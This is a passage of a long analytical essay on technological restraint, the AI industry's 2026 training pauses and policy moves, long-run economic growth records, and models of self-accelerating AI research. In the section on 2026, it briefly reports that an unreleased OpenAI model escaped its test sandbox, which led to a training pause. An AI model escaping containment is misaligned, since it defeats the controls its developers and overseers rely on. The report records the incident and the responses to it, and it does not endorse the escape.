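| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Little, as tests continued underground | Fallout and satellites | Signatories have complied since 1963 |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Faster travel | Noise | Ban stood for 52 years |
| CFCs | Moderate, with substitutes | Air samples | Nearly complete phase-out |

Restraint has lasted longest when those holding back could get most of what they wanted another way. Underground nuclear tests served the same purpose as atmospheric ones, and new refrigerants cooled food as well as the old ones. It has also helped when outsiders could detect a violation without the violator's permission. Full compliance may matter less than whether the other parties learn of a violation in time and can respond without abandoning the agreement.

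AI research does not meet these conditions well. A company that stops building more capable systems has no obvious substitute for them, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. The small number of leading developers is more favourable, since the community of biologists in 1974 was also small, although those biologists were not competing for trillions of dollars.

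There may be many less famous cases. AI Impacts has collected examples of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but did not. Grace's essay on slowing down AI lists several, including geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Published estimates put the cost of a basic programme at a few billion dollars a year, so many governments could afford one alone, but none has started. People can give up even a very valuable technology for decades, and doing so is not always wise. Grace also mentions that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

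We cannot estimate from these lists how often restraint works, because nobody knows how many technologies people have considered and dropped. Suppose inventors consider a hundred attractive technologies, build sixty, quietly abandon thirty, and abandon ten after a public fight. A historian who finds only the sixty and the ten will conclude that people stop 14 percent of attractive technologies, when the true share is 40 percent. Some abandoned technologies, though, were never as attractive as they seemed, and counting them as cases of restraint makes restraint look easier than it is. The cases can refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but we cannot use them to calculate the probability that it would work for AI.

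### The AI industry in 2026

By early December 2026, one company had clearly paused, but there was no clear evidence of an industry-wide slowdown or a lasting halt. The leaders of several companies had endorsed an industry-wide slowdown, but no agreement bound them to one, and METR, an organisation that measures AI systems, found that Anthropic's progress had sped up in the same months.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it removed that promise and, as Semafor reported, would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. With this change, Anthropic adopted the racing argument as company policy. In July, AI employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on tools for pacing development.

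The first large pause followed a safety incident. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for tests. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

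On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the development of AI was inevitable but wanted it to be slow enough for companies and governments to deal with the risks. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both wrote that they agreed. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Trump was sceptical and that Jensen Huang disagreed. Huang is the head of the chip maker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

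OpenAI paused again after another incident in September. It stopped training its most capable models for eleven days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had used the time to strengthen its defences. In a separate review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

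Governments acted in the same weeks, but none of their measures was binding. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue is much less ambitious than the Baruch Plan, but it faces a similar difficulty. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that the American calls for a slowdown were a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. Amodei has made that suspicion more plausible by also proposing tighter limits on the transfer of advanced chips to China.

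### From October to December

OpenAI's pause was over by October. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed a longer delay at Anthropic, which had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was prepared to extend it.

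*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for six weeks gives up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of its lead over a Chinese developer. If every American company paused for six weeks, none would lose ground to another, and most of the lead over China would remain. Competition within the United States is therefore the bigger obstacle to a pause this short, and American law could remove it without a treaty.

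Companies may not be able to remove competitive pressure by themselves. An agreement between competitors to slow down could count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal, according to UA.News. Companies also can't see what their competitors are doing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other labs followed comparable standards. The essay proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, measured partly by perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

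Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, the company had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month". The commentary concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But it is uncertain how much the delay slows Anthropic. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the lost time, while dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work.

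Product releases did not pause either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Delaying a release protects the public from a finished model but, unlike delaying a training run, still lets the company use that model internally to build the next one.

Anthropic's new waiting rule targets this internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait about 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every four months, the voluntary rule would keep its best model out of capabilities research 12 percent of the time, and the law would do so 50 to 75 percent of the time. The actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could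 keep using the previous model.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This could provide some verification, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the companies' steps but says they have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The United States raised a similar concern about intellectual property when it objected to biological inspections in 2001.

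Neither company wants a lasting halt. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and because he expects great benefits and thinks AI can be built safely. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders disagree. Their bill, which remains a proposal, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

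International limits are no further along. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to the US Treasury secretary, agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. During the same visit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

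Britain hopes to do better through the G20, a group of large economies. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which people would stay in control of AI systems, developers would report incidents, and independent experts would assess how companies manage the risks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the compact needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain is prioritising the international agreement over a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Leaders would adopt the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

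## Long-run records of growth

To judge whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, forecasters need an estimate of its normal speed, which they can get by extending records of population and output that go back thousands of years. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* recommends measuring a singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, since smarter people or machines make a difference only by getting more done. Several people who extended such records projected infinite growth in the twenty-first century, and one of their dates has already passed.

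### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species because the members compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

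where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth, and N becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. On such a curve, each doubling takes about half of the time left. With 500 years to go, the population doubles in 250 years, and with 100 years to go, in 50.

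The date was also von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". It nevertheless worked well for more than thirty years. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The table compares the formula with modern estimates:

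| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | about 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | about 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | about 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | about 1% |

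World population fell below the formula's curve in the mid-1990s, and on 13 November 2026 it was about 8.3 billion. Even if the date at which the formula reaches infinity is moved to 2032, the latest its margin of error allows, and the other constants are unchanged, the formula still gives 33 billion people today.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction about twenty years before the population did. It peaked in the 1960s and was below the predicted rate by 1980, but the population was by then far enough above its own predicted level to stay above it until the 1990s. A population count alone would still have seemed to support the formula in 1990, so a test of any claim of accelerating growth should start with the growth rate.

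Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date with their formula. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The errors shrink as the date nears, but each is still between a seventh and a quarter of the time left. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove something similar for a model in which improvements arrive at random and ever faster. In that model, the uncertainty about the time left, as a share of that time, never shrinks to zero as the infinity approaches.

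### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained the curve in a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His mechanism is a loop:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can copy an invention. Twice as many people therefore produce ideas twice as fast.
2. Better techniques get more food from the same land.
3. While most people live near subsistence, extra food allows more children to survive. The population grows until income per person is back where it started.
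4. The larger population has more ideas, and the loop begins again.

It follows that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives almost exactly von Foerster's curve. If 100 million people grow by 0.05 percent a year, 200 million grow by 0.1 percent and a billion by 0.5 percent.

The loop broke at the third step when incomes rose well above subsistence: parents began to have fewer children, and extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today. Von Foerster and colleagues had discussed using laws and heavy taxes to reduce the average to just above two. It has since fallen close to that level, mostly without compulsion, although China is a large exception.

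The first two steps may still hold. More researchers may still produce more ideas, so the loop could restart if something other than people did the research. AI plays that role in later economic models.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of jumps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time:

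| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 9 to 16 days. This estimate starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the fitted industrial mode eventually reaches but the real economy has never sustained. The blog post *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* quotes a press article that gives Hanson's figure for the doubling time since the Second World War as roughly 15 years. Starting from 15 years, the same method gives a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

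In Hanson's data, the economy grew a few hundredfold under each mode before the next one began. World output has grown roughly 200-fold since 1700, so a new mode could plausibly begin this century. Hanson described this evidence as weak, and it is, because the table contains only two jumps.

A theory in which growth comes in separate jumps still implies infinite output in finite time if the jumps continue. David Roodman, who has built his own model of long-run growth, made this point in the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. After a growth mode that doubles output in days, the next mode could arrive within days and double output in seconds.

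### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman's own model, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), is a smooth curve with random shocks. Leaving out the shocks, it says

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date, and B = 1 is Kremer's case. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from world output since 10,000 BC, which means that the growth rate rises by 46 percent each time output doubles. The median date for infinite output is 2047.

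The shocks widen the range of possible takeoff dates, since one bad century slows all later growth. When Roodman restarted the fitted model in 10,000 BC, the takeoff date varied widely between runs. The model also gives infinite output some probability at every future date, so its average forecast for output is infinite and only medians and ranges are useful.

Even the median date of 2047 looks early. Without shocks, the time left before output reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. To reach infinity in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It was growing by about 3 percent, which would put the date around 2080.

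Growth has lagged behind the model for decades. World output has roughly quadrupled since the mid-1970s, so with B at 0.55 its growth rate should have more than doubled, but it fell slightly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-term trend. The model has underestimated growth too. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. The growth rate has therefore changed more abruptly than the model predicts, with a sudden rise around the Industrial Revolution and a long flat stretch recently.

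### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all depend on figures for periods when nobody counted the world's population or measured its output. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

The datasets aren't independent either. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's pre-1500 figures draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones preferred their figure for AD 1 partly because it fitted the smoothly rising curve they expected. A smooth curve in such data may therefore reflect only that expectation.

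Garfinkel thinks that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. When he fitted a growth equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes steady exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 1, but Garfinkel puts little weight on the estimate because the data are so bad.

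Paul Christiano, who took the other side in the discussion, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable. He gave a simple argument that growth sped up even before modern times. On the standard figures, population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, which is far too much. But the argument is sensitive to the population estimate for AD 1. If the population was higher then, so that it only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which Christiano considers much more plausible.

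He still prefers continuous acceleration. Three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. The period since 1500 has the best data, and growth accelerated through most of it. Garfinkel replied that a single transition lasting a few centuries would look the same. He also noted that potatoes and maize from the Americas raised population in the Old World after 1500, which was lucky and not obviously part of any trend.

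A few growth spurts can look like one smooth curve if the observations are far enough apart. Continuous acceleration can also be mistaken for separate spurts. When Christiano simulated noisy, continuously accelerating growth, two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted the results well. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, calls past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, and a more definite conclusion would be hard to justify.

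Better data from rich countries point to a one-off change. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. The economist Brad DeLong therefore argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that we may never see such a profound change happen so quickly again.

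The steady growth of the United States over the past 150 years is stronger evidence against continuing acceleration than its length in years suggests. Defenders of acceleration can answer that 150 years is short compared with ten thousand, but counting doublings is more informative than counting years. At 2 percent a year, income doubles every 35 years, so the United States has had more than four doublings without a lasting acceleration, while a millennium of slow ancient growth might contain only one.

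### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's version covers much more than economics. His law of accelerating returns, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), holds that the rate of change in evolving systems tends to increase exponentially. When one technology reaches its limits, a new one replaces it and progress continues. In a 2001 essay he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the time. One can get this number by assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each decade at its final speed:

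10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The arithmetic is fine, but "a year of progress" has no unit. Unlike the price of computing, the amount of progress between the invention of writing and the invention of printing cannot be measured.

Kurzweil plotted the time between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and the gaps get shorter towards the present. Critics objected that he had picked the events after the fact, so in 2005 he published a chart that combined fifteen lists made by other people, and it showed the same pattern.

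This answers the charge that he chose events to suit himself, but everyone who made those lists was also looking back from modern times. Suppose an author remembers ten important events from the last century, ten from the nine centuries before it and ten from the nine thousand years before that. The average gap between events shrinks about tenfold at each step towards the present, whatever the real pace of change was. An author with the same habits in 1500 would have drawn a similar chart, with change speeding up towards 1500. A proper test of the law would need a rule for choosing events that was fixed in advance and did not favour recent ones. The milestone charts have no such rule, so they add very little to the evidence from computing prices.

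### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year and looks for early signs of it in American data.

His model depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, cheap computing eventually stops adding to growth, because production still needs people and materials that computers can't replace. If it is above one, businesses spend a growing share of their money on information capital, such as computers and software, which helps produce more of itself, and growth rises without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10 percent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages explode too, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

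Nordhaus derived six tests from this model:

| What the test looks for | What the American data showed | Result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous | None |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a decline to 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed | None |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
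| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Failed | None |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though the share of computers themselves recently fell | Passed | More than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | No broad acceleration | Failed | None |

The dates for the two tests that passed come from extending the trends until the share reaches 80 percent, the level at which growth in the simulation passes 20 percent a year. He also checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods whose prices were falling quickly. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending moved very slightly away from such goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

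Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* reports that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. The count is slightly less harsh in the 2017 version, where the first test is only ambiguous. Nordhaus (2021) published a revised set of tests. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, these include wages, whose growth was slowing when it should have been accelerating, and the price of capital goods, which was falling only slowly outside computing. One reader of the post replied that, based on economic arguments of this kind, the chance of a singularity by 2100 was below 50 percent, but still thought it could come soon.

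The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence about AI that can replace people entirely. In Nordhaus's own example, going from two pilots to one on an aeroplane doubles the productivity of pilots, but going from one to none makes it infinite. If most of the gain comes when the last person leaves, the earlier trend gives little warning, and extending it in a straight line will give too late a date.

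### One history

Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is the closest thing we have to a second run of history. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people have more ideas, the largest regions should have progressed furthest. By 1500, the larger regions did have higher population densities, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. This evidence doesn't depend on guesses about world population in 10,000 BC, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

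The number of separate improvements in a single history limits how reliably anyone can tell whether growth is accelerating. If each improvement makes the next ones arrive 10 percent faster, an observer who records every improvement and knows the original pace needs about 15 of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent risk of error either way, according to the formula of Li and colleagues. If each improvement doubles the pace, four are enough. Hanson's history has two jumps, both dated from poor records, and its original pace was unknown.

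The long-run record is still enough to reject the idea that the growth rate is constant, since growth was far slower for most of history than it is now. Despite his doubts about the data, Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the probability of at least one more jump above one half. He gives no date for it, and a date can't be estimated from two jumps thousands of years apart. Von Foerster had 24 data points, but they all came from the same feedback loop, and his forecast failed when people started having smaller families.

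## Economic models of self-accelerating research

AI systems could restart Kremer's loop between population and ideas, because a developer can run as many copies of a trained system as its computers allow. Better software adds research effort, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Progress would keep accelerating only if the first effect were stronger than the second.

### The equation

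Most models of the loop build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it is

increase in A per year = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure A by how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, which means that A grew about 2.5-fold a year.

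The exponent λ measures how well extra effort pays. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. Keeping the growth rate steady therefore requires more and more researchers, a pattern economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

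If research effort (E) grows steadily, software (A) eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. When r is 1.4, software doubles 1.4 times each time effort doubles. One can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their owner has a fixed number of chips. If new software needs half as much computing, the owner can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

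A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Each time A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though machines do all the work. In this model, an explosion follows only if r is above 1, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines.

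In a Cambridge working paper of September 2026, Chan and colleagues put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Li and colleagues, who use these values in their examples, report a 90 percent interval for r from 0.73 to 2.09. With the central values, each doubling takes about 24 percent less time than the one before.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Other models cap λ at 1. Growth data determine the ratio r better than they determine λ and β separately, so one can keep r at 1.39, lower λ to 1 and get a β of 0.72. This still produces an explosion, but a slower one.

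### How long the explosion takes

Write s for λ − β. Whenever A rises by 1 percent, the growth rate rises by s percent. If A is growing at a rate g, then g itself is growing at a rate of s × g, and it follows that 1/g falls by exactly s every year. It reaches zero, which means infinite growth, after

1 / (s × g) years

where g is the growth rate at the start. Take a g of 1 a year, which multiplies A by 2.7 in a year and is close to the recent pace. With s at 0.2, the value of 1/g falls from 1 to 0.8 after one year and reaches zero after five. With s at 0.05, it takes twenty years. The table sets β to 1, so that s is simply r − 1:

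| r | Years to infinity if g starts at 1 | Years to infinity if g starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Never | Never |
| 1.05 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1.39 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.09 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If a forecaster estimates r at 1.1, give or take 0.05, the explosion takes between 7 and 20 years. The published interval is far wider, ranging from no explosion to one that takes less than a year. Even if r were known exactly, the date would still depend on λ. With r at 1.39, lowering λ from 1.40 to 1 increases the time from 2.6 years to 3.6.

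Li and colleagues took a probability distribution for r that matches the published interval and assumed that software initially doubles about every four and a half months. This gave a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. In that case, the median time to infinity was 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The mean time was infinite, because values of r barely above 1 give enormous waits. A forecaster who uses this model should therefore quote the median and a range rather than the mean.

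Automation could greatly speed up software progress even if r is slightly below 1. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human, since it would be faster and would never stop. Suppose that automation raises total research effort fiftyfold overnight, that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, and that software was growing at a rate of 1 a year. The growth rate jumps to 23 and, because r is 0.8, immediately starts to fall. Software still improves more than 5,000-fold in the first year, and growth takes almost five years to return to its old rate. Most people would call that an explosion, although the formula never reaches infinity. The calculation assumes that only research effort limits progress, which is probably wrong.

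### How early an observer could tell

Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, each multiplying A by a fixed factor. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the time the model takes to reach infinity varies between runs. With the Cambridge values and improvements of 1 percent each, it takes between 15.5 and 17.9 months in nine runs out of ten. If each improvement doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

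Their test for acceleration, again with a 5 percent risk of error, gives these results for the same explosion:

| Effect of each improvement on A | Improvements the observer needs to see | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | Just over a week |

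An explosion would therefore give useful warning if it came in many small steps, but if it came from a few breakthroughs, it would be almost over before anyone could be sure it was happening. If each improvement doubles A, a government that needs twelve months to respond has a 14 percent chance of being too late, even if it starts on the first day.

These figures are close to a best case because the observer sees every improvement and knows when the acceleration would have begun and how much each improvement would speed up the next. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the original pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. Outsiders see only published AI models and whatever companies choose to report, but they might have other evidence that Li and colleagues' model leaves out, such as a company's records of which work AI did.

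### Delays between generations

The equation treats the feedback as instantaneous, but a developer has to finish, test and deploy a new system before it can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time needed to complete one cycle of this loop. He shows that progress cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

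Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles the quality of the software, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. After a year the software is 1,024 times as good. If the pattern continues, it is about 69 billion times as good after two years. This growth is much faster than exponential, but the quality is finite at every date. Economists' usual equation cannot represent such a case, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it reaches infinity in finite time. Ord thinks this makes a literal singularity somewhat less likely than the standard models suggest.

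Li and colleagues reach the same result by adding a fixed delay to the equation. The delay removes the infinity, but progress is still unmanageable. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the number of doublings completed so far eventually doubles about every six months.

The waiting period that Amodei wants to make law would set a minimum time between generations. But the mathematical result applies only when all of the feedback passes through this delay, and work done with the previous model would bypass it.

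Moving AI researchers to other work can also slow the loop. If a company permanently assigned half of them to safety, the explosion would still happen, but it would take 2.6 times as long with λ at 1.40. To turn the explosion into exponential growth, the company would have to raise the share assigned to safety as capability grew, to 47 percent when the software is ten times as good as today's and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as good. Even then, safety research could fall behind if new safety ideas were much harder to find.

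### Tasks that only people can do

Everything so far assumes that AI can do all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, that part can become a bottleneck. Suppose a project has ten equally large tasks and AI does nine of them instantly and for free. The researchers can all move to the tenth task, so the project goes ten times as fast. Improving AI at the other nine tasks won't speed the project up any further.

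*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises several models that rely on this effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) found that AI could in principle cause a growth singularity by replacing people in research, but that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded. In Jones and Tonetti's (2026) model, AI takes over tasks in both making goods and finding ideas. Growth remains slow for a long time because the tasks do not easily replace one another and human labour improves slowly. Charles Jones calls the slowest tasks "weak links".

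How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which also decided the outcome in Nordhaus's model. Near zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions, as in the example with ten tasks. The table gives the most that automation could multiply research output with unlimited computing, using a formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

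| Share of tasks AI can do | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 in his own estimates. At that value, gains can be very large despite bottlenecks, but they still have an upper limit if the share of automated tasks stops rising.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) obtain a different result because the automated share of tasks keeps rising in their model. Bazzichi and colleagues report that growth in this model can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Tadepalli's formula gives one possible threshold. With λ and β both at 1, each doubling of AI technology must remove more than 24 percent of the tasks that still need people if the elasticity is 0.61, and more than half if it is near zero. At that pace,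 growth can become infinite even if some tasks always need people.

A bottleneck task can prevent explosive growth only while it remains hard to automate. Economists who expect bottlenecks to last can point to the many industries in which the hardest tasks went unautomated for decades. But AI systems have recently improved at many kinds of research work at once. Economic models cannot show which pattern will continue, because the modeller chooses the speed of automation as an assumption.

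Competition could also weaken the loop. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose between safe, small improvements and risky combinations of distant ideas. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals replace each invention sooner, which reduces the reward for taking the risk. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as automation begins, then turn to smaller improvements once it passes a certain level. Innovations arrive more often, but each adds less, and total growth may slow if firms become cautious enough.

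### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

In the basic equation, a thousand weak researchers can always replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection matters because A in the standard models measures efficiency, so a rise in A gives the owner more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore thinks "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a better name for what these models describe. He regards the models as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

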